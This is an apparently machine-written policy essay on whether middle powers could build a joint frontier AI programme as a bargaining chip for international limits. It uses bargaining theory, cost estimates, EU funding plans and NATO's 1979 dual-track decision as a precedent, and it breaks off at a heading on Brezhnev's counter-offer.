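# Building AI capability as a bargaining chip for international limits

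## Building a capability in order to trade it away

Build-to-bargain is a strategy in which a state starts or expands a capability while offering to give it up in exchange for limits on others. The programme is then a bargaining chip, because at least part of its value to the state comes from what others will concede to stop it. NATO tried this in 1979, when it prepared to deploy new missiles in Western Europe and offered the Soviet Union arms-control talks at the same time.

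In an AI version of this strategy, a group of countries, perhaps the EU states with Canada, the UK, Japan and South Korea, would pay for a shared programme to build AI systems as advanced as any in the world. The group would tell the United States and China, the two current leaders, that it will halt the programme if both accept limits on their own development and finish it if they refuse. The hope is that two governments that would ignore a plea from countries without such a programme will make some concessions to avoid a third competitor.

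Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, work through a scientific problem and plan a course of action. A model at the frontier this year will probably be well behind it next year.

Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Training, the process that produces a model, takes an enormous amount of compute. It costs the same however many people later use the model, so countries might gain by sharing the cost. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. By its figures, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 together had 79,000.

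Middle powers are rich or technically strong states other than the United States and China, such as the EU states, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Abecassis and colleagues call them "bridge powers" and argue that none could sustain a frontier programme alone, but a group could. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States and China across the whole AI industry and should instead seek enough capacity and bargaining power to keep dependence from turning into subordination.

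### Threats and assurances

The reasoning behind such an offer comes from Cold War writing on coercion. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps an opponent from starting something, from what he called compellence, which makes an opponent do something. A state can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, but to compel, it has to move first, and often it can show its commitment to an action only by beginning it and continuing until the other side gives way.

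Build-to-bargain is compellence in this sense and has the same difficulties. The side that starts the action has to be able to tolerate it for as long as the pressure takes to work, so a programme that exhausts its sponsors' budgets in two years cannot sustain a three-year negotiation. The action also needs a time limit because, as Schelling wrote, "There has to be a deadline, otherwise tomorrow never comes." The deadline must leave the other side enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. The demand is also harder to state. "Stop where you are" is clear enough, but "go back" raises the question of how far, and a call for limits on frontier AI raises many more questions.

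A threat must also come with a promise. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the person who stops can expect not to be shot. Schelling observed in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the book's opening chapter, that the prospect of certain death may stun a victim but gives no choice. So the builder must convince the other side that it will carry out its threat if they refuse (a credible threat) and keep its promise of restraint if they agree (a credible assurance). Assurances are weakest in compellence, because someone who forces an opponent back a mile has trouble showing in advance that they won't demand a second mile.

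Announcing either of these does very little to make it believable. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon modeled a case in which one state declares what it would fight for before another decides how much to take. If a state loses nothing by making a declaration, it will make whichever one gets it the best treatment, whatever its real intentions, so the other state learns nothing. A signal is informative only if sending it requires a sacrifice that a less determined state might not make. Fearon counts building weapons among the common ways to send such a signal.

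Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) then divided costly signals into two types. Leaders sink costs when they spend money up front that they can't recover, for instance on mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they back down, usually because voters who heard the promise would punish them. In the model, leaders never bluff with either type, and they do better on average by tying their hands, though this brings a higher risk of war.

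A half-built AI programme both sinks costs and ties hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that military mobilisation does the same, because it costs money whatever happens but also raises the chance of winning. Once a model allows for both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Money spent on data centres is likewise gone whatever happens, but it also brings the owner closer to a working frontier model. Heavy spending is therefore decent evidence, but not proof, that a coalition means to finish.

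Money already spent on a capability makes it cheaper to finish, so the threat to build it becomes more credible but the assurance that the government will give it up becomes less so. This problem matters more for build-to-bargain than for ordinary threats. Public commitments that tie a government's hands can also weaken the assurance. A government that has promised its voters a home-grown frontier model will be hurt politically by trading it away, unless it also promised the trade.

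Some facts about a programme are also hard to prove. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. Japanese leaders knew that their army was much better than the Russians assumed, but they could not use this to win concessions. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan. A coalition with a new training method would face much the same problem, because it could demonstrate its progress only by showing its rivals something worth copying.

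### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Bluffing is only half of Fearon's account. Two states can understand each other perfectly and still fail to reach a deal that both prefer, because one of them will later have a reason to break it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and his main example is a state whose power is growing. Suppose it would win a war today with probability w₁ and in the next period with a higher probability w₂. It cannot bind itself to be as modest in its demands then as it is now. Its declining rival does better to attack at once if

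δw₂ − w₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is the rival's cost of fighting and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives each period relative to the one before. Put roughly, attack pays when the expected loss of power is large compared with the cost of war. The declining state need not fear an attack on itself. What it fears is the peace it will have to accept once the other has grown stronger.

A coalition closing in on the frontier is a rising state of this kind. It may sincerely promise to stop, but once the United States and China have slowed down, finishing its programme would be worth more to it than before, because it would then be the sole leader. A superpower that foresees this could accept the offer, refuse it, or wreck the programme by cutting off its chips, by sabotage or, in the extreme case, by force. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong,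 applies Fearon's two mechanisms to a race for superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

Fearon does allow that a rising state can sometimes remove other states' reason to attack it by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. An AI coalition might do this by putting its chips under joint custody or dismantling a data centre, which would be much more persuasive than only signing an agreement.

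### Five conditions

Taken together, these arguments suggest that build-to-bargain can work only if five things hold.

1. Completion would hurt the other side. Nobody pays to stop a programme they would barely notice.
2. Completion is likely. What counts is the estimate in Washington and Beijing, which may be much lower than the coalition's own.
3. The builder would really stop. This calls for verification, the means by which each party checks that the others keep to a limit. Even an honest coalition would keep its trained researchers and much of its know-how, and with them some latency, the ability to produce a capability quickly without yet having it.
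4. Accepting limits costs the other side less than refusing.
5. The programme does not set off more building than the deal would end.

The worry about extra building is an old one in arms control. Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, argued that a state facing an opponent's bargaining chip needs chips of its own to cancel it, particularly if both insist on ending up equal. Each then arrives at the talks with programmes it might not otherwise have started, and whatever the agreement leaves out goes ahead. If an offer has a one in five chance of success, it reduces dangerous building on average only if the deal would end more than four times as much as a refused offer would add, even before counting what rivals build during the talks.

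### An invented example

The numbers below are made up, and serve only to show how the conditions interact. They describe how one superpower might rank four outcomes.

| Outcome | Value to the superpower |
|---|---|
| It refuses limits and the coalition's programme fails | 100 |
| It accepts mutual limits and the coalition stops | 70 |
| It refuses limits and the coalition's programme succeeds | 60 |
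| It accepts limits and the coalition keeps building | 45 |

Let p be the chance that the programme succeeds. Refusing is then worth 100(1 − p) + 60p, or 100 − 40p, to the superpower. Accepting is worth 70 if it trusts the coalition completely, so even then it accepts only if 70 is more than 100 − 40p, which requires p to exceed 0.75. In general, p must exceed the superpower's loss from accepting limits (here 30) divided by its loss if the programme succeeds (here 40).

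If the superpower does not trust the coalition completely, it must allow for the chance that the coalition will take the concession and continue its programme, which would leave the superpower with 45. Let q be the probability it assigns to a real stop, and let p be 0.9, so that refusing is worth 64. Accepting is worth 70q + 45(1 − q), which exceeds 64 only if q is above 0.76. A higher p lowers the q required. With p at 0.8, q must be above 0.92. Even with p at 1, when the programme is certain to succeed, q must be above 0.6, so a coalition thought to have only an even chance of keeping its promise gets no deal.

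The size of the harm matters just as much. If the coalition's success would reduce the superpower's payoff by only 20 instead of 40, refusing is worth 100 − 20p, which never falls below 80, so no value of p produces a deal.

A change in how the superpower's leaders see the race may shift the result with less effort than building more capability. Suppose they come to think that an unrestrained race is dangerous in itself, and subtract 20 points from both outcomes in which they refuse. Refusing is now worth 80 − 40p, and with a trusted coalition the threshold for p drops from 0.75 to 0.25. However, a government that already sees the race this way may need little pressure to accept limits.

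### Two buyers

The real offer needs two superpowers, while the example has only one. In June 2026, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described the race between the two governments as unregulated in any meaningful sense and saw little sign of an arms-control agreement. The governments opened talks on AI that autumn.

Each superpower wants limits on the other, probably more than it wants a middle-power programme to end. This helps the coalition, which is offering each of them part of something it already wants. But neither superpower can be sure the other will keep to a limit. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings do not help, because the one who trusts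 wrongly may not survive to the next one. American and Chinese leaders are in roughly that position if they believe that a lead in AI could be decisive.

The coalition's threat makes refusal worse for both superpowers, but it doesn't make either one's promise more believable to the other. In the earlier case with p at 0.9, if cheating by the rival superpower would also leave the first one with 45, the first needs both the coalition and its rival to keep their word. If it gives the coalition a 0.9 chance of stopping and its rival a 0.8 chance of complying, and treats the two as independent, the joint chance is 0.72. That is below the 0.76 it needs, so it refuses, though it would have accepted if only the coalition's promise had been in doubt.

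### Chips and capabilities

A country that builds a capability purely as a bargaining chip would gladly never finish it, while one that wants the capability for itself would build it even if nobody offered anything in return. Most proposals for a middle-power programme are of the second kind. Abecassis and colleagues want frontier models chiefly to protect sovereignty and economic strength, and mention only in passing that they would be "valuable cards" in later negotiations. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) sketches a programme costing roughly $500 billion over four years. It was written just after the US government had used export controls to take a leading American model, Fable 5, off the market for a time, and its aim is to own a system that Washington cannot switch off. A country that builds for that reason will not easily trade the system away. Forethought, a research group, gave the opposite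 advice in 2026. It argued that middle powers should build up other kinds of leverage and use it to demand a pause, but should not develop frontier models, because catching up with the United States looks very hard.

In practice the distinction blurs, partly because of the bargaining logic itself. In the invented example, suppose the coalition values a finished programme at 40, in its own units, if the others keep racing, and mutual limits at 25. If finishing would cost more than 40, nobody will believe that the coalition means to finish. If the remaining cost falls below 15, finishing leaves it with more than 25, so it would rather have the programme than the deal. The coalition can therefore use the programme as a bargaining chip only while the remaining cost is between 15 and 40, and every month of construction brings that cost closer to the point where it would rather finish.

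Hayes described how the people around a programme push it the same way. An opponent will not make concessions for something its owner plainly does not want, so the owner has to develop the system vigorously and argue in public that it is necessary. Spending accumulates, officials and contractors stake their careers on the system, and some people who hear the argument come to believe it. Any of these groups can make it politically painful to trade the system away. Bargaining value can also be an excuse for a programme that somebody wanted all along. Scoville (1977) thought it had become the most effective justification for a new weapon, especially when the weapon's military usefulness was in doubt.

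Gerard Smith and Paul Warnke, who had led the American side in the strategic arms talks of the 1970s, pointed out that a weapon the country really needs does not have to be justified as a bargaining chip. *The bargaining chip theory*, a December 1982 opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, reports their remark. It also gives a tally by someone who had taken part in such talks, which found that supporters had at some point called virtually every American strategic weapon of that decade a bargaining chip, and that the United States deployed all of them in quantity except missile defences.

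## Proposals for a shared middle-power frontier AI project

Two published plans set out in detail how middle powers could build a frontier model together. Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers and policy specialists that includes the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, released the first in November 2025. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, released the second in June 2026. Abecassis and colleagues argue for a joint programme but say little about its cost, while Leicht estimates the cost and doubts that anyone will pay it.

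### The case for pooling

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country without frontier models has two bad options, which they call dependency and weakness. It can rely on American or Chinese systems, whose owners could then copy its data, keep the best models for themselves, demand worse terms of trade or cut off its access. Or it can limit its use of those systems and fall behind in productivity, science and military strength.

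Open models, which anyone can download and run, may not keep middle powers near the frontier. In late 2025 some of them trailed the best closed models by only about three months on certain capabilities, but the group expects security agencies to block the release of open models once these become dangerous enough, which would widen the gap. National AI companies don't solve this problem either, because each country pays for its own infrastructure and still ends up behind.

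The remaining option is a partnership whose members would share compute, data and researchers. They would start with public supercomputers such as Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000 AI chips, and add the much larger data centres that the EU calls gigafactories. The researchers would work together at a few core sites. Most training data is already public, so on data the members would save money by splitting the cost of experts to label and clean the rest.

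The group is optimistic about recruiting. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates how many researchers a partnership could rely on, because it includes people who were born in those countries but have spent their careers in California.

The projected costs are modest. Abecassis and colleagues project that the world's leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading cluster of chips about $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They extrapolated from past growth rates, and they also list forecasts of clusters costing hundreds of billions. Besides a training run and a cluster, a programme has to pay for salaries, failed experiments and the next generation of models. They do not expect the project to match American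 spending. They hope that new methods and a narrower focus will make up some of the difference, as happened with the Chinese developer DeepSeek and France's Mistral, though they acknowledge that both stayed below the frontier.

According to the plan, a partnership "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence" in diplomacy. Its members would have more say over international AI rules and could keep the United States or China from writing them alone. This is plausible for safety standards, because other governments would listen to countries that had a working model and the people who built it. It is much less plausible for limits on frontier development itself, because a superpower would have little to fear from a model well behind its own.

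### The June 2026 withdrawal

The dependency argument gained an example seven months later, on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

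Leicht argues that the US government was worried about cybersecurity at home and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool it had at short notice. Allies lost access to Fable 5 as a side effect. He reasons that if the frontier matters and Washington can cut off allies like this, a country without its own frontier system is at the mercy of those who have one. He leaves open whether both premises are true.

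He was more measured about the episode in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. American customers had lost Fable 5 too, he said, so the United States had not supplied its own market while shutting out others. But the episode had frightened many people in allied countries and made export controls on models a realistic prospect in Washington sooner than he had expected.

### What the frontier would cost

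The separate costs behind Leicht's $500 billion add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Spending to hold off political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Temporary compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Grid improvements and power generation | $10 billion |
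| Energy running costs | $3 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents, first 18 months | $3 billion |

The largest item covers about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five or six large nuclear reactors. He assumes that the programme needs about as much compute as one major American lab has already scheduled, since it would serve fewer customers but might run more experiments. He says he is no expert on chips or data centres and claims only that his figures are the right order of magnitude.

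Leicht argues that the training costs sometimes cited for Chinese models, supposedly a few million dollars, cover only the final training run. A lab also needs compute for experiments, for further training after the main run, and for its own coding agents, AI systems that write and run software and already do much of the work of building the next model.

Staff are expensive because the programme would have to offer cash where American labs offer shares. Some 3,000 technical employees would cost $40 billion, more than $3 million per person per year. Leicht also allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year. That figure looks wrong, since their pay would come to less than $5 billion over four years, but the discrepancy hardly affects the total. He thinks the new hires would also bring techniques that the labs keep secret, though he expects them to bring fewer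 as labs restrict what each employee knows.

The $80 billion for politics would go towards cheaper electricity, payments to regions that host data centres, and money for people hurt by the project's progress. Leicht calls this "effectively a package of bribes." He expects AI to become more unpopular while the programme is under way, and voters may not want to pay for more of a technology that frightens them.

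### Who would join, and how long it would take

He told 80,000 Hours that his ideal coalition would consist of the EU, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. He doubts that the UK, Japan or South Korea would join at the start, because each still hopes to do better by negotiating with Washington on its own. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia, and perhaps New Zealand. Washington would have good reason to draw these members away too, for instance by offering one of them new data centres and an exemption from export controls.

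To prevent this, Leicht proposes that members pay most of their contribution upfront, with no way to withdraw it. A company built like an American lab would spend the money, and a senior official in each country would handle all contact between the company and that country's government. The members would own the company and could later sell part of it to private investors.

This arrangement suits a coalition that wants the model, but it would hinder one that wanted to trade it for international limits. Governments would recover their money only if the lab succeeded. If they agreed to halt the lab's work, their shares would be worth little, so every finance ministry in the coalition would have a reason to oppose the deal.

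Leicht expects that, if things go well, the project would produce a rudimentary model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening, and a frontier model about two years after launch. For roughly those two years, a coalition would have only an unfinished programme to use as a bargaining chip, and the United States could easily stop it because the chips and the best coding agents are American. Leicht would protect the chip supply by threatening to withhold the chipmaking equipment and materials that American companies need. He also counts on Washington not taking the project seriously until it is too late to interfere.

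That last assumption is a serious problem for build-to-bargain. A coalition that wants concessions needs Washington to believe early on that the programme will succeed, but once Washington believes this, it has a reason to cut off the coalition's chips.

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that starting the project six months later would add at least $100 billion to its cost, because chips would become harder to buy, the leading labs would pull further ahead and Washington would grow more alert. He added that by the time governments agreed on $600 billion, they might need $1 trillion. On that estimate, the project would already cost at least $600 billion in December 2026.

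He does not expect any of it to happen. He can't think of a treasury that would gladly pay for its share of a speculative venture with no clear customers, and he would rather see allies offer data centre sites in return for guaranteed access to American models. He'd change his mind if that approach failed and governments also became willing to pay. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, also concentrates on access to foreign models, because a successful European project would cost so much.

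### Are half measures worthless?

A coalition unwilling to spend $500 billion might fund a smaller programme, but Leicht thinks this would waste its money. It would get what he calls a fast follower, a lab that stays some months behind the leaders. If the United States keeps its best models to itself, the follower will have no access to the models it needs to imitate, and a second-place lab wouldn't protect anyone. If the United States keeps selling them, countries can buy them instead of building their own.

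Abecassis and colleagues write that the investment is "not all-or-nothing," because even a partnership that failed to reach the frontier would bring researchers home, produce good datasets and help governments use AI in public services. They add, however, that only frontier-competitive models would reduce the risks of dependency and weakness, which narrows their disagreement with Leicht. He grants that a follower can be useful and would welcome one that ordinary economic policy could produce, but he objects to building a large joint project around it.

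Both sides are asking whether a second-rate model would protect its owners, but to work as a bargaining chip it would only have to cause problems for the US or China. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht described how it might do this. If a follower stayed four months behind and released its models openly, American companies would have four months to earn money from each advance before a free alternative appeared. The US government would have the same four months to prepare before terrorists and hostile states had the same capability.

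A programme that is useless for sovereignty could therefore still have some value in a negotiation, though probably not much. Chinese developers already release strong open models, so one more follower doing the same would only add to an existing problem. A group of democracies would also have trouble making a threat that amounts to arming terrorists.

### AI latency

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) propose something less ambitious, which they call AI latency, in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, published in Lawfare in May, a month before the withdrawal. They argue that Europe does not need its own frontier model but should be able to build a "good enough" one quickly if it loses access to foreign systems. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. Japan, for example, has no nuclear weapons but has the plutonium and the industry to make them fairly quickly.

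In normal times, a group of willing countries would run a permanent lab that adapts open models, much as Singapore does in its SEA-LION programme. They would share computing and data, train people in every stage of model building, and have government offices practise switching suppliers. They would also agree in advance on what counts as an emergency, such as sudden export restrictions, to avoid arguing about it while services were failing. Ward-Jackson and McBride do not estimate what this would cost, but they reject full independence partly because a complete European digital industry might cost $300 billion and take a decade to build.

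The June withdrawal lasted 19 days. Nobody could have trained a replacement in that time, but a prepared government could have switched to an open model it already knew how to run. Latency suits that kind of interruption, but it depends on a steady supply of good open models, which Abecassis and colleagues expect to end.

As a bargaining chip, latency has little to offer, because a model deliberately kept behind the frontier wouldn't worry a superpower much.

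### What governments have actually committed

Europe is offering far less money than Leicht's plan calls for. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that the EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion and hoped for another €20 billion from private investors. Firm commitments at that point totaled only about €1 billion. Abecassis and colleagues had counted on five such sites having their chips by 2027.

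Seven sites of the minimum size would hold 700,000 chips. That is many times what the G7 members other than the United States had combined in October 2025, but less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks a frontier programme needs, and the chips would still be American. Power is also a problem because electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to a Commission report cited in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026).

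The closest project to a shared lab is EFAI, which seven European countries launched in Paris in December 2026. It is a non-profit research laboratory with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. One billion euros is about 0.2% of Leicht's total.

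Larger figures exist, but they are plans and estimates. CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) covers a proposal from November. Earlier that month, after a summit in Dublin, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe needed €500 billion for AI, including more compute and top models of its own. She expects the money to come from private investors and the next long-term EU budget, according to trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). Her official figure is similar in scale to Leicht's, but it is an estimate of need and covers more than a single lab.

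The EU also has a Frontier AI Initiative, for which the European Commission gathered advice from more than 100 experts. According to the summary accompanying the Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026), the experts warned that the next one to two years could be decisive. The summary gives no budget for the initiative.

TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) reports that Canada is joining the European network of shared supercomputers. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$2 billion over five years for AI computing. Japan promised in November 2024 to put at least ¥10 trillion into chips and AI by 2030, and South Korea budgeted roughly ₩10 trillion for AI in 2026. None of these national programmes funds a shared frontier model.

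The largest American companies spend far more. In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* put planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together they may spend as much as $740 billion. Leicht's programme would average $125 billion a year, less than any one of the four. He warns against reading too much into such comparisons, because these companies need compute to serve billions of people and a new lab would not. Still, the EU's entire gigafactory plan, including private money, comes to about $34 billion, less than a quarter of what Meta may spend in 2026.

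### No offer to stop

These plans claim leverage from building, but none of them attaches an offer to stop.

At the close of the Paris conference in December, French President Emmanuel Macron said that Europeans had "no other choice" but to accelerate and that "we can win this race," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026, offers about $10 million for work on building middle powers' leverage, using it to make AI safer, and helping the great powers coordinate. Its advisers include Bengio and Leicht. But the call focuses mostly on assets that middle powers already hold, such as their place in the chip supply chain, their capital and their markets, and the foundation expects that the first AI systems able to automate AI research will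 almost certainly come from the United States or China. No government or published plan appears to have paired a middle-power frontier programme with an offer to halt it in exchange for limits on others.

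## NATO's dual-track decision of 1979

On 12 December 1979, NATO's foreign and defence ministers approved new nuclear missiles for Western Europe and, in the same document, offered the Soviet Union talks on limiting them. None of the AI plans proposes such a combined decision. Eight years later, the INF Treaty eliminated the new missiles and the Soviet ones that had prompted them, which makes the dual-track decision the main precedent for build-to-bargain. However, many of the officials who designed it wanted to deploy at least some missiles whatever Moscow did, and the European countries that pressed for the missiles never owned them.

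### The Soviet SS-20

In 1977 the Soviet Union began to field a missile that NATO called the SS-20. It had three warheads, and its mobile launcher made it hard to find and destroy. Draber (2014), in *NATO’s 1979 Dual-Track Decision*, puts its maximum range at more than 5,000 km, enough to hit Western Europe from well inside the Soviet Union but not to reach the United States.

The US Government's September 1979 planning paper, *US Proposal for NATO Long-Range TNF Modernization*, projected that the Soviet Union would have 297 SS-20 missiles by 1985, with 198 of them placed where they directly threatened Western Europe. Even if Moscow retired all its older missiles in this class, its warheads in the class would increase from about 2,000 to about 2,500. If it retired none, it would have more than 3,000. NATO had 156 American F-111 bombers, some ageing British Vulcan bombers and some submarine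 missiles. It had been without comparable land-based missiles since President Kennedy removed the last ones after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

The Soviet military seems to have thought of the SS-20 mainly as a replacement for obsolete missiles. *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009), a collection of declassified American records, includes an analysis by Arva Floyd of the State Department. Floyd argued in August 1979 that Soviet planners saw the missile as a backup for destroying NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe if war came and their conventional air attack failed to do so. A Soviet general later admitted that "we did not anticipate some of the consequences of their deployment."

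### The fear of decoupling

NATO's strategy of flexible response was to meet an attack at whatever level seemed necessary and then escalate, from conventional weapons to short-range nuclear weapons to the strategic missiles that could destroy Soviet cities. By the 1970s the last step had become hard to believe. The two superpowers had roughly equal strategic arsenals, so an American president who used them to save West Germany would invite the destruction of American cities. If Moscow decided that no president would take that risk, the American arsenal would no longer protect Europe. Allied officials called this danger decoupling.

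James Callaghan, Britain's prime minister from 1976 to 1979, recalled in an interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1987) that he had become increasingly aware of the question of whether America would risk its cities over an attack on Europe. He credited Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, with seeing early that a rung was missing from the nuclear ladder.

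NATO wanted missiles in Western Europe that could reach Soviet territory because it could use a few of them without launching an all-out nuclear war. With these missiles in place, the Soviet Union could no longer expect to attack Europe while its own territory stayed safe.

Schmidt and Michael Quinlan, the senior thinker on deterrence at Britain's Ministry of Defence, both favoured new missiles but disagreed about why. Barton explains in *“The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies”?* that Schmidt worried about an imbalance between Soviet and Western forces in Europe. Quinlan thought that talk of a separate European balance itself contributed to decoupling, because it treated European and American security as separate. He saw the problem as a gap in NATO's own options for escalation, which would exist even if the Soviet Union had no SS-20s.

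This difference affected what NATO could offer in a negotiation. If NATO needed its missiles only because of the SS-20, it could do without them once a treaty removed the SS-20. In Quinlan's view, a treaty could reduce the number of missiles NATO needed, but never to zero.

### Schmidt's speech, the neutron bomb and Guadeloupe

The superpowers were already negotiating over nuclear weapons in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), but these covered only weapons that could reach the other superpower's homeland. The SS-20 could not, so it fell into what Europeans called the grey zone. By Schmidt's account, President Gerald Ford promised him in May 1975 to include the missile in the talks, but nobody wrote the promise down and Ford lost the next election. On 28 October 1977 Schmidt raised the issue publicly in a speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, calling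 for a military balance in Europe as well as between the superpowers.

That month NATO set up a High Level Group of defence officials, with an American chairman, to study its nuclear forces in Europe. By the spring of 1978 the group's members had agreed on an "evolutionary upward adjustment" in long-range weapons, without specifying what that would be. President Jimmy Carter's administration had not endorsed this and did not yet think the SS-20 required new missiles.

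A dispute over the neutron bomb helped change the Carter administration's mind about putting new missiles in Europe. In June 1977 the Washington Post revealed American plans for the bomb, a warhead designed to stop Soviet tanks that kills mostly by radiation and does less damage to buildings. Carter wanted the allies to agree to station it, which started a bitter argument in West Germany. Egon Bahr, of Chancellor Schmidt's own Social Democratic Party, called it a symbol of the perversion of human thinking. Schmidt objected that Washington was pushing a purely American nuclear decision onto its allies. Carter put off production in April 1978, which made the alliance look indecisive.

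Spohr Readman (2010) argues in *Germany and the politics of the neutron bomb, 1975-1979* that the neutron bomb affair damaged Schmidt's authority at home but also gave him an opportunity to voice the first ideas behind the dual-track decision. In Washington, it added to the pressure to strengthen European confidence. A review for Carter in August 1978 compared four options: leaving things as they were, only deploying, only negotiating, or doing both. According to the review, leaving things as they were would be a "completely inadequate" response to German concerns, and deploying without negotiating might badly damage relations with Moscow. The combined option had the fewest drawbacks.

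Carter, Callaghan, Schmidt and the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, met on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe on 5 and 6 January 1979. According to Carter's notes, Giscard told the others that the West had to develop a capability it could trade for the SS-20s, and Carter agreed. The records contain few plainer statements of the idea of building a capability in order to bargain with it. Schmidt talked about a missing link in flexible response. He was also cautious about confronting Moscow, and Carter wrote that he was "somewhat concerned" by Schmidt's attitude "toward appeasing the Soviets." Lutsch's *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* quotes a speech Schmidt gave in Hamburg two months later, in which he said that West Germany was not a nuclear state and did not want to "lead in this field."

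### What the ministers decided

The communiqué that NATO (1979) issued after the Brussels meeting approved two kinds of American missile, each with a single warhead.

| Missile | Number | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Pershing II, a ballistic missile | 108 launchers | Fast strikes on urgent and hardened targets, replacing the shorter-range Pershing I-A |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | 464 missiles | Slower strikes on a wider range of targets |
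| Total | 572 warheads | |

The High Level Group had wanted more than a token force, partly to give Moscow a reason to negotiate, but it did not try to match Soviet numbers. The historian Raymond Garthoff, whom Burr quotes, explained that a Western force equal to the Soviet one might have implied that Europe could fight a nuclear war without the American strategic arsenal, and so caused the decoupling that NATO feared.

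The ministers also agreed that the United States would withdraw 1,000 of its nuclear warheads from Europe, where it had more than 7,300 in the 1970s. The new missiles had to fit within the lower total, so the United States would have to remove other warheads as it deployed them. Governments could therefore tell voters that the decision did not add to the number of nuclear weapons in Europe. The United States gave up little by withdrawing the 1,000 warheads, because they were outdated and the Pentagon had wanted to remove them for years.

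The first missiles would arrive near the end of 1983. The four-year gap gave diplomats time to negotiate, but the September planning paper attributes it to production. The Pershing II alone still needed $458 million of research and development. NATO therefore had to bargain with weapons that did not yet exist, as an AI coalition would have to bargain with an unfinished model.

West Germany, Britain and Italy agreed to take missiles. Belgium also agreed but postponed carrying out the decision for six months to see how arms control developed, and the Netherlands put off its own decision until 1981. France did not take part in the meeting. West Germany was to receive all the Pershing IIs and the largest share of the missiles overall, but it had made clear in October 1978 that it would accept new ground-based missiles only if other NATO countries did too. Its diplomats warned that it could otherwise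 be isolated.

On the second track, the United States would propose talks with the Soviet Union as soon as possible. The talks would deal first with land-based missiles. Any limits had to set equal ceilings and rights for both sides, and each side had to be able to verify the other's compliance.

The communiqué says that success in arms control could "modify the scale" of what NATO needed, and that NATO would examine its needs in the light of concrete results. It does not promise to cancel the missiles if the Soviet Union removes its own. Later descriptions make the offer sound simpler. The introduction to *NATO's Dual-Track Decision* in German History in Documents and Images describes a threat to deploy from 1983 if the Soviet Union had not stopped stationing SS-20s by then. A summary on NATO's own page for the *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels* gives the purpose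 of the arms-control effort as "to obviate the need for such deployments." Neither condition appears in the communiqué. A Soviet official reading it in 1979 could reasonably have concluded that a concession would reduce the number of NATO missiles but might not eliminate them.

### Brezhnev's counter-offer

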